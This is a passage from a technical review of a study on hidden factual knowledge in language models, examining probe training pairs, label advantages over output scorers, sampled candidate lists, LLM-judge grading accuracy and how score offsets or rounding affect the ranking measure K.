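Knowledge-aware probing uses each training question twice, once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one, so a feature that depends only on the question cannot reduce the training loss.

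Another common approach, used by Azaria and Mitchell, pairs the gold answer with a wrong answer that the researchers make up. Gekhman and colleagues warn that a model usually assigns such answers low probability, so the probe may learn to detect how likely the model is to produce an answer instead of whether it is correct. They therefore used wrong answers that the model generated.

*Circe* (2026) gives an example of a probe failing when the source of the answers changes. It tested the probe that Li and colleagues had trained on TruthfulQA's ready-made answers, and a classifier trained on labels built automatically from Wikipedia, on answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written itself. Across four benchmarks their AUC ranged from 0.46 to 0.58, close to chance, even though one of the benchmarks was TruthfulQA. This result shows that the choice of training pairs can determine whether a probe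 works, but it doesn't show that likelihood caused the failure.

Gekhman and colleagues didn't train probes on the alternative sets, and they say they haven't checked whether the risks they describe occur in their setup. They argue that their conclusion doesn't depend on this, because a single good internal scorer is enough to demonstrate hidden knowledge. That is correct, but it leaves open how much knowledge-aware training contributed to the probe's results and whether the method creates a bias of its own.

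### Whether the probe could have learned likelihood

The training pairs may bias the probe toward answers the model is likely to generate. The correct answer in each pair comes from greedy decoding and the incorrect one from sampling at a high temperature, so the correct one should nearly always have the higher generation probability, P(a|q). A probe that only tracked this probability would separate the training pairs almost perfectly. The researchers rejected fabricated answers to avoid this problem, but their procedure seems to reintroduce it in a weaker form. This is an inference from the design, since the study doesn't report the probabilities of the training answers.

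In the Volvo example, the probe ranks the test candidates very differently from P(a|q). "BMW" has by far the highest generation probability, but the probe ranks it fifth out of six. The probe's top candidate is "Volvo Buses", which has the lowest generation probability. If the probe had learned only likelihood, the two rankings would be much the same.

Gekhman and colleagues also counted the test questions where none of the 1,000 samples was correct, the gold answer had a generation probability below 0.01, and the probe still ranked it above every wrong candidate. On average, 7.2% of questions met all three conditions. The paper's introduction gives 9% for a looser description of these cases. All the samples were wrong for 56% of questions, so the probe ranked the gold answer first in roughly one in eight of those. A scorer that ranked answers by P(a|q) would almost never put the gold answer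 first in such cases.

These cases show that likelihood can't be the whole explanation, but the probe could still be using it in part. The probe could also have learned to prefer the style of names in the dataset, if they have a recognisable one, such as a full official title. Every correct answer in the training set exactly matches a gold answer in the dataset, and the answers in the 7.2% are also gold answers, added by hand to the model's own samples. Such a preference is less likely because the correct training answers were also the model's own greedy outputs, so they can't have been unusual for it.

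A direct test would be to train the probe on pairs in which the wrong answer is at least as probable as the correct one. Such pairs could come from questions where the model samples the correct answer but assigns a higher probability to a wrong one, although the researchers would then need other evidence of the model's knowledge of the fact.

### Labels for the probe but not for its competitors

The researchers trained the probe on 4,000 labelled pairs and used additional labelled questions to choose its layer. The three output scorers received no training. Some of the probe's lead could therefore come from the labels rather than from information found only in the hidden states.

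The prompts add to the imbalance. Gekhman and colleagues revised the question-answering prompt until the models reliably named the right kind of entity, but they didn't optimise it further, and they acknowledge that a carefully written one might perform significantly better. For P(True) they report a single prompt, which doesn't show the model its own sampled answers for comparison, although Kadavath and colleagues had found this helpful. By contrast, they chose the best probe from one candidate per layer of the model. This matters more than in an ordinary comparison because the definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every external scorer, and the study uses only three fixed ones to represent them all.

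One reply is that the probe's training data contain none of the tested facts. The probe can learn from the labels which combination of activations indicates a correct answer, but not who made the Volvo B58. If it ranks "Volvo Buses" first because of a link between that company and that bus, the link must come from the model.

The amount of training data also seems to matter little, since the probe did nearly as well with 250 questions per relation as with 500. Gekhman and colleagues give this as evidence that the probe had enough training. The result also suggests that the probe was learning something fairly simple and general, because a classifier that was memorising facts or names would probably keep improving with more examples. But it only partly answers the objection about fairness. Even with half the data, the probe received 2,000 more labelled pairs than the output scorers did, and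 an output scorer might learn just as quickly. When Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned models to judge answers, 1,000 graded examples were almost as useful as 20,000.

Labels are often most useful for correcting a score that is consistently too high or too low, but such corrections don't affect K, which depends only on the order of the candidates. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) gives P(True) and a linear probe the same training data, the kind of equal treatment the objection calls for. However, it uses the data to adjust P(True) by isotonic regression, which can stretch or flatten a score but never reverse the order of two candidates. The adjustment may greatly improve calibration, but it can't raise K and could lower it by creating ties. To raise K, a trained external scorer has to combine several pieces of information from the output.

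### What a trained external scorer would add

A simple version would use the same labels as the probe to fit weights to the scores that the researchers already had:

S(q, a) = w₁ log P(a|q) + w₂ log P_norm(a|q) + w₃ (z_A − z_B)

It could also include individual token probabilities, or the margins from several differently worded checking prompts. If its K came close to the probe's, most of the gap would be due to labels. If the probe kept its lead, there would be much stronger evidence that the hidden states contain information these outputs don't convey.

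The existing training pairs are poorly suited to this test. Their correct answers are nearly always more probable than their incorrect ones, so the scorer would probably put most of its weight on log P(a|q) and fail on test questions where the model assigns a wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one. A fair comparison would need pairs with closer likelihoods, or weights fitted to the full candidate lists of the development questions.

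Liu, Pan and colleagues ran a similar comparison, though with a different measure. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether a model's answer was correct. One version had only features based on token probabilities and entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Another also had hidden activations, and both learned from the same labels. On TriviaQA, their AUCs compare with the best untrained output score as follows:

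| Model | Best untrained output score | Trained on output features | Trained with hidden activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.882 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.773 | 0.811 | 0.897 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.853 | 0.861 | 0.874 |

Training on labels improved the output scores, and adding hidden activations improved them further. The labels alone accounted for between a fifth and two fifths of the total improvement. These shares can't be assumed to hold for K, because the AUCs are pooled over questions and a method can raise them by recognising hard questions, which wouldn't raise K. If similar shares did hold for K, a comparison with untrained output scores would overstate the hidden states' contribution, but the hidden states would still contribute something.

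Fine-tuning the model is a more powerful way to train its output. Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned six models to give the right verdict on a prompt much like the one for P(True). They used LoRA, a method that adds a small number of trainable weights to a model. On the open-ended version of MMLU, the fine-tuned verdicts were better calibrated than a probe on the original model's hidden states and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, the probe used only the last layer, whereas Gekhman and colleagues could pick the best one. Fine-tuning also alters the hidden states, so the result concerns a slightly different model from the one whose knowledge is being measured.

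Fine-tuning can turn a probe's score into an output. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes models trained to state the confidence that a probe had assigned to their answers, which made their stated confidence much better calibrated. The definition of hidden knowledge depends on what the output reveals, so it allows the odd conclusion that such a model has lost its hidden knowledge without learning any new facts. The probe was of little use for choosing between answers, where it nearly tied with a majority vote over the model's samples. Neither the probe nor the fine-tuned model could detect wrong answers that the model gave consistently.

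Trying many checking prompts and keeping the one that performs best on the development set would give P(True) the same kind of advantage that the probe gets from the choice of layer, without changing the model. Of the possible improvements to the comparison, this probably takes the least compute, since each extra prompt requires only one more pass per candidate.

Correctness can also be predicted from the text of an answer, without access to the model that wrote it. Villuri and colleagues had models write logical conclusions, then trained a classifier on ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness. For a model with four billion parameters, the classifier predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the hidden states. The wrong conclusions were often fragments, which made them easy to spot. Names of companies and people offer fewer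 such clues, but a classifier that used only the number of words and any overlap with the question would be a sensible check on the Volvo result.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares a probe on a model's own hidden states with a probe on a different model's hidden states, and counts only the difference as evidence of knowledge that the first model alone has. In experiments by Liu, Pan and colleagues, the difference was sometimes negative. A classifier using Gemma-7B's activations scored Llama-2-7B's answers with an AUC of 0.925, compared with 0.897 using Llama's own activations. A probe's success can therefore reflect widely known facts, or patterns in the answers that any capable model would detect. The result doesn't show that Llama lacked the facts, since Gemma may have encoded more of them.

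This control would be more demanding for K than for a pooled AUC. A general text encoder can detect that a question is obscure, but unless it has stored the manufacturer of the Volvo B58, it can rank "Volvo Buses" above "BMW" only by using clues in the wording. Training such an encoder on the same 4,000 pairs and scoring the same candidates with it would estimate how much of the probe's K comes from labels and wording alone.

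## How the candidate answers are collected and graded

K can change a great deal depending on which candidates are listed and which of them count as correct, as in the Volvo question. Gekhman and colleagues took their questions from an existing dataset and most of their candidates from the tested models, and used another language model to grade the answers.

### Four relations out of 24

The questions come from EntityQuestions, a dataset that Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues built to test search systems (*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, 2021). They chose 24 relations from Wikidata, leaving out those with only a few possible answers, such as gender. For each chosen relation, they wrote a question template such as "Where was [E] born?", where [E] stands for the subject. The facts came from T-REx, a collection that pairs Wikidata facts with Wikipedia sentences expressing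 them.

Each fact has a matching sentence in Wikipedia, so it probably appeared at least once in the training data of any model trained on Wikipedia. Outsiders can't confirm this for Llama, Mistral or Gemma because their developers haven't published the training data. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, avoided this problem by studying OLMo 2, a model family whose training corpus is public, so they could count how often an entity's name appeared in it. Many subjects in EntityQuestions are obscure, and Gekhman and colleagues think this is probably why their models answered so few questions correctly.

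Gekhman and colleagues wanted relations that are hard to guess and have a single, clear answer. "What kind of work does [X] do?" is too easy to guess, because there are relatively few professions and some are very common. "Where was [X] born?" is hard to guess but unclear, because a city and a country could both be right. Seven relations were too easy to guess, twelve were too unclear, and five met both criteria. The researchers dropped one of the five, a person's child, to save computation and because it often requires much the same knowledge as naming a spouse. The remaining four were spouse, manufacturer, record label and author.

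These four relations don't meet the criteria equally well. A spouse is nearly impossible to guess, but a large record company can be the right answer for hundreds of artists. Companies also have parents and divisions, which is why "Volvo" counts as correct when the gold answer is "Volvo Buses". Some questions have several correct answers, because artists change labels and people remarry. The researchers removed questions with more than one gold answer, but this only helps if the dataset lists all the answers. If it lists only one of an artist's two labels, the other counts as wrong, and a scorer loses credit for ranking it highly.

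They also removed duplicates and any question that contained its own gold answer. The Volvo question passed this filter because it contains "Volvo" but not "Volvo Buses". From what remained, they drew 500 questions per relation, discarded those with grading errors, and set aside a tenth for choosing the probe's layer. The test sets had these sizes:

| Relation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
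|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 445 | 400 | 425 |
| Record label | 447 | 430 | 442 |
| Manufacturer | 430 | 412 | 421 |
| Author | 448 | 441 | 447 |
| **Total** | **1,770** | **1,683** | **1,735** |

### A thousand samples and the gold answer

The full set of plausible answers to a question about someone's spouse would include the names of about 8.2 billion people, too many to score. A random selection would consist mostly of names that any scorer could reject. Gekhman and colleagues therefore took the candidates from the model being tested, which produced one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1 for each question. These candidates included tempting wrong answers like "BMW".

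A larger sample would probably have added little. When Mistral answered author questions, the last 200 samples increased the total probability covered by the list by only 0.003. The lists are still long. The spouse questions produced 314,880 answers to grade across the three models, or about 200 to 250 different answers per question.

The researchers added the gold answer when it was missing from the samples, which happened for 64% of questions on average. For 56% of questions, none of the samples were correct. For the other 8% or so, the model gave a correct name that wasn't the gold answer. For example, Gemma produced "Volvo" but never the gold answer, "Volvo Buses".

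By coincidence, the researchers also dropped about 8% of questions for a different reason. Every sample for these questions was correct, so there were no wrong candidates to rank. They note that they could have set K to 1 for these questions. Leaving them out makes the relative gap (the probe's lead in K divided by the K of the best output score) look larger, because every scorer would have scored perfectly on them. For example, if the average K on the remaining questions were 0.84 for the probe and 0.60 for the best output score, the relative gap would be 40%. Including the dropped questions with a K of 1 would change the averages to 0.853 and 0.632, and the gap to 35%.

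The test sizes above seem to include the dropped questions. Together with the development questions, they total 1,872 to 1,968 of the original 2,000 per model, so earlier filters removed at most 6.4%. The averages therefore probably cover about 1,600 questions per model.

Ye and colleagues selected questions in the opposite way. To find facts that OLMo 2 could not have learned, they took questions about events after its release and kept only those that three models never answered correctly in 11 attempts each. They warn that this favours questions the models fail, and also report results without the filter. Gekhman and colleagues could similarly publish a second set of averages that gives the dropped questions a K of 1.

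### A list that disadvantages generation probability

An answer with probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples. That chance is almost 100% for an answer with a probability of 0.01, 63% for one with 0.001, and 10% for one with 0.0001. Most of the wrong candidates are therefore on the list because the model gives them a relatively high probability. The model gives a low probability to the gold answers that the researchers had to add, since any answer with a probability above 0.003 would have had at least a 95% chance of appearing. The way the list is built therefore puts P(a|q) at a disadvantage.

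The effect can be large. For example, if there are 100,000 possible names and the model assigns a higher probability to 150 wrong ones than to the gold answer, K for P(a|q) over all the names is 0.9985. If the samples contain 140 of those 150 names and 60 wrong names that are less likely than the gold answer, the gold answer outranks only 60 of the 200 wrong candidates, and K is 0.3.

Using difficult candidates makes sense, because ranking the right spouse above billions of strangers is weak evidence of knowledge. But these candidates are especially difficult for P(a|q), because the same probabilities are used both to select the wrong answers and to score them.

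P(True) is not used to choose the candidates, so the selection affects it only if a model tends to give higher P(True) scores to the answers it is likely to generate. The Volvo scores are mixed evidence for this tendency, because Gemma gave a high P(True) to "BMW", its most likely answer, but a slightly higher one to "Volvo Buses", which it never generated. The selection could affect the probe in the same way, particularly if its training pairs led it to score likely answers higher.

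The reported gaps compare the probe with P(True) because it was always the strongest output score. The disadvantage to P(a|q) therefore doesn't directly inflate the gaps, though it could still affect them indirectly through P(True). The researchers could check this by exchanging the lists, so that Llama, for example, scores the wrong answers that Gemma and Mistral produced. They already have most of those answers and their grades, so they would mainly need to compute new scores.

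In an appendix, Gekhman and colleagues compare K with and without the added gold answers. The additions consistently raised K for P(a|q), though one might expect them to lower it. This doesn't show that the lists are fair to P(a|q), because the researchers set K without the gold answer to 0 whenever a model produced no correct sample. K then rises as soon as the added answer outranks a single wrong candidate. In 97% of the cases where K rose for P(a|q), the model had produced no correct sample.

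The additions never raised average K*, the stricter measure, for P(a|q), and they lowered it in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and relation. By contrast, the probe's K* rose in every combination, and its K rose much more than K for P(a|q) did.

The Volvo question shows what can happen when the samples already include a correct name. K changes as follows when "Volvo Buses" joins the other five candidates:

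| Candidates | Generation probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without "Volvo Buses" | 3/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 4/4 |
| With "Volvo Buses" | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Generation probability beats P(True) until the correct answer is added, which improves P(True) and puts it ahead. This is only one question, and the researchers discuss how the additions affect P(a|q) and the probe but not P(True). A more informative comparison would use only the 44% of questions with at least one correct sample and leave out the added answers. Every candidate, correct or wrong, would then be on the list because the model sampled it, and no K would be set to 0 by convention.

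### Grading by another model

Exact string matching would miss most of the correct answers, so Gekhman and colleagues used a language model to judge any candidate that did not match the gold answer exactly. They chose Qwen2.5 14B Instruct because it is larger than the three tested models and belongs to a different model family.

Asking the judge for a verdict directly did not work well enough, and neither did simply asking it to reason first. The researchers instead wrote a short procedure for each relation. For spouse questions, the judge follows these steps:

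1. If the gold answer isn't a person, report a faulty gold answer.
2. If the proposed answer isn't a person, mark it incorrect.
3. If both answers refer to the same person, mark the proposed answer correct.
4. Otherwise, check again that they are different people. Mark the proposed answer incorrect if they are, and report an error if not.

Sometimes the judge's reasoning was correct but the letter it gave as its verdict was wrong. The researchers caught such cases with simple rules. For instance, a verdict of "correct" should not follow a final step that contains the word "different". If an error remained for any candidate, they removed the whole question, because a list with missing candidates could distort K.

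The second step also keeps implausible replies on the list as wrong answers, including "None", which the prompt for Llama and Mistral allows. Unless the researchers removed such replies separately, a model that sensibly gives "None" a high probability gets a lower K for P(a|q). P(True) and the probe can avoid this by giving "None" a low score.

A few correct candidates include an explanation, as in "Helen. This answer relates to the Greek mythology context." Each version with a different explanation counts as a separate correct answer, and long answers like these usually have a very low generation probability. Gekhman and colleagues kept them after checking that removing them did not affect the findings.

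To test the judge, the researchers labelled 1,080 answers by hand. Wrong answers outnumber correct ones by about 60 to 1, so a random sample would have contained very few correct answers. They took 540 answers the judge had accepted without an exact match and 540 it had rejected, then weighted the results to reflect the full dataset. For the spouse relation, there were 669 exact matches, 2,887 other accepted answers and 311,324 rejected ones. The researchers confirmed 129 of the 135 accepted answers they checked for this relation, which implies about 2,757 correct ones among the 2,887. Adding the exact matches gives 3,426 correct answers out of 3,556 accepted, or a precision of about 96%.

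The results for all four relations were:

| Relation | Judge precision (%) | Judge recall (%) | Exact-match recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 96.4 | 100 | 19.5 |
| Author | 94.0 | 100 | 35.0 |
| Manufacturer | 90.8 | 100 | 18.6 |
| Record label | 100 | 100 | 39.6 |

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge or exact matching accepts. Exact matching would have counted between 60% and 81% of the correct answers as wrong, so using a judge was worthwhile. The judge's accuracy was above 99% for every relation, but this means little because marking every answer wrong would be about 98% accurate.

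The precision figures slightly overstate the judge's reliability because they include exact matches, which are automatically correct. Without exact matches, the judge's precision on manufacturer questions falls to about 89%, so roughly one in nine of the answers it accepted was wrong.

The recall estimate of 100% is uncertain because, for each relation, it is based on finding no mistakes among 135 rejected answers. That result is compatible with an error rate of up to 2.2%. Among the 311,324 rejected spouse answers, a 2.2% error rate would mean about 6,800 missed correct answers, twice as many as the judge found. The true number is probably far lower, because most rejected answers are presumably the names of other people. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that recall is likely to be slightly below 100%, but their sample is too small to show how far below.

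### The effect of a wrong label

Suppose a question has 21 candidates and a scorer ranks the only correct one first. All 20 pairs of a correct and a wrong candidate are in the right order, so K and K* are both 1. Now suppose the judge mistakenly accepts the wrong answer in third place. That leaves two "correct" candidates and 19 wrong ones, which makes 38 pairs. The top candidate outranks all 19 wrong ones, and the mislabelled one outranks 18, all but the one in second place. K falls to 37/38, or 0.974, and K* falls to 0.

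Gekhman and colleagues use K as their main measure partly because it is less sensitive to such errors. But how much an error changes K depends on where the mislabelled candidate ranks. If the judge had accepted the last-ranked candidate, K would have fallen to 19/38, or 0.5. The better a scorer is at ranking wrong answers near the bottom, the more this kind of mistake lowers its K.

K and K* can also fall when the judge rejects a correct answer. Suppose a scorer ranks two correct names at the top of the 21 candidates. If the judge rejects the first, K falls from 1 to 19/20 and K* falls from 1 to 0, but both stay at 1 if it rejects only the second.

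The hand check implies that the judge wrongly accepted about 130 spouse answers. If each belonged to a different question, they would affect roughly 9% of the spouse questions. That is enough to matter for K*, even though every scorer is graded against the same labels. Random errors pull every scorer's K towards 0.5 and so tend to narrow the gap between scorers. But the judge's errors may not be random, because it seems more likely to accept a wrong company if the name resembles the gold answer. That would favour any scorer that relies on similar wording.

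Labels also affect the probe's training. Villuri and colleagues found that labels produced by heuristic rules can create an apparent signal for a probe, and that this signal persists in transfer tests. The training set that Gekhman and colleagues used is fairly well protected against this. Its correct examples all match the gold answer exactly, so the judge can introduce an error only by rejecting a correct name that is then used as the example of a wrong answer.

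### A single wording

The study uses only the EntityQuestions wording of each question, so it can't show whether rewording the questions would change how well a scorer ranks the answers or how large the gap between scorers is.

With a fixed list of candidates, adding more wordings can lower K* but never raise it, so the published K* values are upper limits for these candidates. K could rise or fall, and by different amounts for each scorer.

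A different wording could also change the list of candidate answers. "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" is awkward English and doesn't mention a bus. If it did, Gemma might produce "Volvo Buses" on its own, though the mention would also give it more information. A paraphrase that adds no information, such as "Who makes the Volvo B58?", would be a fairer test. Drawing 250 samples from each of four such paraphrases would take about as much computation as drawing 1,000 from one, and would show how many of the missing correct answers depend on the template.

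## Whether the probe's lead reflects knowledge of the fact

On average, the probe that Gekhman and colleagues trained reached a K 40% higher than the best output score did. They attribute the gap to facts that the hidden states contain but the outputs don't fully express. But a probe could also score higher for other reasons. The model might separate right answers from wrong ones well but put the cutoff between "correct" and "incorrect" in the wrong place. The probe might have learned to recognise difficult questions, or certain kinds of answers, such as long or famous names.

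Splitting a score into four parts shows which of these could affect K:

S(q, a) = c + d(q) + f(a) + m(q, a)

The constant c is the same for every question and candidate, d(q) depends only on the question, and f(a) depends only on the candidate. The remainder, m(q, a), depends on the combination of the two. This split works for any scorer. For P(True) and the probe, it applies to the value before the sigmoid, and the sigmoid doesn't affect the order of the candidates.

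K compares a correct answer a with a wrong answer ã to the same question, so c and d(q) cancel:

S(q, a) − S(q, ã) = [f(a) − f(ã)] + [m(q, a) − m(q, ã)]

A misplaced cutoff changes c, and the difficulty of the question changes d(q), so neither should affect K. How an answer looks changes f(a), which does affect K. Knowledge of who made the Volvo B58 belongs in m(q, a), because "Volvo Buses" is correct for this question but wrong for most others.

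### A cutoff in the wrong place

Villuri and colleagues asked models to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. One model's cutoff between YES and NO was so far off that its answers were useless. The 600 problems came from 30 proof structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. Every problem appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single edit, usually a switch between a positive and a negative statement.

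The model Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. It also answered YES to another 503 false conclusions that the researchers generated with fixed rules. Yet its logit margin, the raw score for YES minus the raw score for NO, was usually higher for true conclusions than for false ones, with an AUC of 0.887. A linear probe reached 0.964 on proof structures absent from its training data.

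The margin was positive on every trial and averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, where the answer switches from YES to NO. Subtracting one fixed number from every margin raised accuracy to 81%, again on structures that the researchers hadn't used to choose the number. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. It moved the average margin to nearly zero, largely preserved the trials' ranking by margin, and raised accuracy to 82%.

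The same offset accounted for much of the models' sensitivity to prompts. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer labels and option order, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The margin's AUC varied much less than accuracy did. The version of Qwen3-0.6B without training on human preferences also answered YES to nearly everything, so that training did not create the offset.

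Larger models placed the cutoff better, and the probe's lead over the margin shrank:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy with adjusted cutoff (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| AUC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead (from unrounded values) | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

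The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's mainly because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin directly avoids that problem.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge was already present in the output scores. This is a fair criticism of studies that compare a probe with a model's written answers, but it doesn't explain the gap on entity questions. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with P(True), which is the sigmoid of the logit margin. K uses only the order of the scores, and the sigmoid preserves that order, so their comparison was already equivalent to one with the margin.

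The Volvo question illustrates this. The table converts Gemma's P(True) scores back into margins, subtracts 3 from each, and converts them into probabilities again:

| Candidate | Correct? | P(True) | Margin | Margin minus 3 | New P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | 0.980 | 3.89 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.980 | 3.89 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| BMW | no | 0.941 | 2.77 | −0.23 | 0.44 |
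| Volvo | yes | 0.926 | 2.53 | −0.47 | 0.38 |
| BMW engines | no | 0.245 | −1.13 | −4.13 | 0.02 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | very low | very low | ≈0 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, Gemma would accept two candidates instead of four, but K would still be 5/8. Choosing a separate cutoff for each question wouldn't change K either, since that only changes d(q).

An offset that varies with the candidate can change how candidates rank. If a model tends to call famous companies correct whatever the question, that tendency is part of f(a) and can put a famous wrong answer above an obscure right one. Villuri and colleagues recommend comparing probes with both the plain margin and output scores that correct for such tendencies. For entity questions, one could take a candidate's margin and subtract its average margin across other questions about the same relation. This would still be an external scorer, because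 it uses only output probabilities. Averaging over real questions is probably safer than using a meaningless placeholder. When Villuri and colleagues tried placeholders to correct Qwen3-0.6B's offset, the estimates varied by two standard deviations, and accuracy rose only to 55.9%.

Even a constant offset could lower K through rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models, neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart, which leaves only 26 possible scores from 0.9 to 1. A model that leans strongly towards "correct" could score many of its 200 or so candidates in that range, producing ties, and K counts every tie as a failure. The published Volvo scores fit this pattern, since 0.980, 0.941 and 0.926 are the rounded values of 251/256, 241/256 and 237/256. Three random scores in that range would all fit about one time in 60, so the match suggests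 bfloat16 rounding but doesn't prove it. If rounding did cause the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group", some of the probe's lead may come from the number format. Ranking the candidates by margins computed at higher precision would show whether it does.

The logic results also give reason for caution about the size of the gap. Calculating the relative gap from AUC instead of K gives the probe a lead of 9% for Qwen3-0.6B but only 1% for Qwen3-8B, which is about the size of the models that Gekhman and colleagues tested. However, the 8B model had little room to improve, since its margin misranked only about 2% of pairs of true and false conclusions, compared with about 1% for the probe. The entity questions were much harder for the models that Gekhman and colleagues tested, which answered only about one in five correctly.

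Villuri and colleagues also tried a maze task, which may be a closer match in difficulty. The prompt describes an ant's moves on a grid, and the model judges whether a stated final position is correct. On paths of two or three moves, which Qwen3-0.6B could only partly follow, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a relative lead of 20%. On longer paths both were close to chance, at 0.538 and 0.581. A probe may therefore add most when a model has partly worked out the answer. Still, logic and maze prompts contain everything needed to find the answer, so they are a limited guide to facts a model must recall.

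### The difficulty of the question

If a sign that the subject is obscure is equally strong in the hidden states for "Volvo Buses" and "BMW", it belongs to d(q) and can't help a probe rank them. K is also unaffected if difficult questions only bring the candidates' scores closer together by multiplying them all by the same positive number, because this doesn't change their order.

Measures that compare answers to different questions don't have this protection, so question difficulty can account for much of a probe's success. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times on each token. The model judged whether statements in small logic puzzles were true, false or unknown. A probe on the hidden states for the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the final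 answer would be right, with an AUC of 0.758. The probabilities of those tokens gave an AUC of only 0.515.

Kirin then repeated the test on 1,164 new questions, using a baseline that combined the token probabilities with six facts about each question, including its length, the number of proof steps and which option was correct. This baseline reached 0.681, almost the same as the probe's 0.683. But in 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. This comparison is close to what K measures, and the difficulty of the question can't explain the probe's lead.

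On factual questions, much of the information about difficulty comes from the names alone. In *Masked by Consensus*, probes given only the names and nouns in each question kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over chance on three factual datasets. They were probably detecting how familiar the model was with the subject.

The main experiment in *Masked by Consensus* tested whether a model's hidden states contain information about its own success that another model's states lack. It used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Each probe predicted whether one model would answer a question correctly. On the full test sets, probes on another model's hidden states did about as well as probes on the model's own, except that probes on Gemma's own states did slightly better on factual questions.

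One reason is that any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a sign that Gemma will be right is usually a sign that Llama will be right too. The researchers therefore ran a second comparison using only questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. On these, a model's own states gave better predictions for all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but they gave no advantage in mathematics.

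*Masked by Consensus* puts the factual advantage at about 5%. This is not a difference of five points in AUC, but the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own states covered:

share covered = (AUC_own − AUC_other) / (1 − AUC_other)

When the larger Qwen3-32B was added to the analysis as another source of hidden states, the AUC differences for the three smaller models were between 0.015 and 0.034. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference was 0.034 and the share 6.8%, which implies AUCs of about 0.53 for its own states and 0.50 for the best alternative, both close to guessing. These figures are averages over layers, and choosing the best layer raised the differences to between 0.03 and 0.08.

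Selecting questions by disagreement also puts the other model's states at a disadvantage. If Llama's hidden states contain a sign that Llama will be right, that sign is misleading about Gemma whenever Llama is right and Gemma is wrong. The result is good evidence that hidden states contain some model-specific information, but it doesn't show how useful that information is on ordinary questions.

The result also doesn't apply directly to K. The probes are applied at the end of the question, before any answer, so they would give every candidate the same score and have a K of 0. The experiment does add evidence about recall, since the advantage on factual questions appeared between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the layers and grew in later ones. This fits the idea that models retrieve different facts from their parameters, which the entity-question probe would have to detect if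 its ranking reflects stored facts.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that hidden states show whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether the result is true. If so, probes would have trouble telling right answers from wrong ones that come from the same recall process. "BMW" is probably such a wrong answer, because the name B58 has a real connection with BMW. Gemma's probe still ranked "BMW" fifth out of six, but that is one case. Since K averages over all the wrong candidates, a probe could get a high K by rejecting names weakly related to the subject and still fail on the few strongly related ones. Calculating K separately for the two groups would show whether this happens.

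### The look of the answer

Candidate answers to the same question also differ in ways unrelated to the fact in question. Some names are longer or more famous than others, and some answers are of the wrong type. "BMW engines" isn't a company, and "None" isn't the name of a spouse. A probe that detected only whether an answer was a company would rank "BMW engines" below both correct answers in the Volvo example, and so order two of the eight pairs correctly.

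Other clues depend on the question as well as the candidate, so they are part of m(q, a) even though they aren't knowledge of the fact. Married people often share a surname. A French title makes a French author more likely, and a singer's country narrows down the record label. A scorer could use such clues to rank answers fairly well without having stored the particular marriage, book or contract. Taking the wrong answers from the model's own samples reduces this problem, because most of those answers are presumably plausible too, but it doesn't remove the problem entirely.

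The training data could have taught the probe to tell clean names from malformed ones, because its wrong examples came from high-temperature sampling, which makes odd or garbled replies more likely. In the test, every question has at least one clean correct name, and some of the 1,000 samples are likely to be malformed. Gekhman and colleagues don't report how many training or test answers were malformed, so this is only a possibility.

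Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, and a ten-feature text classifier using this kind of clue beat a probe. Adding the hidden states did not improve the classifier, so the experiment couldn't show that they contained any further information about logic.

The same researchers also measured how much a probe could learn from a candidate alone in their YES-or-NO task. They removed the premises from the prompt, or replaced them with premises from a different problem, and tested probes on Qwen3-0.6B's hidden states:

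| What the model read | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|
| Candidate with its own premises | 0.962 |
| Candidate with premises from another problem | 0.828 |
| Candidate without premises | 0.817 |

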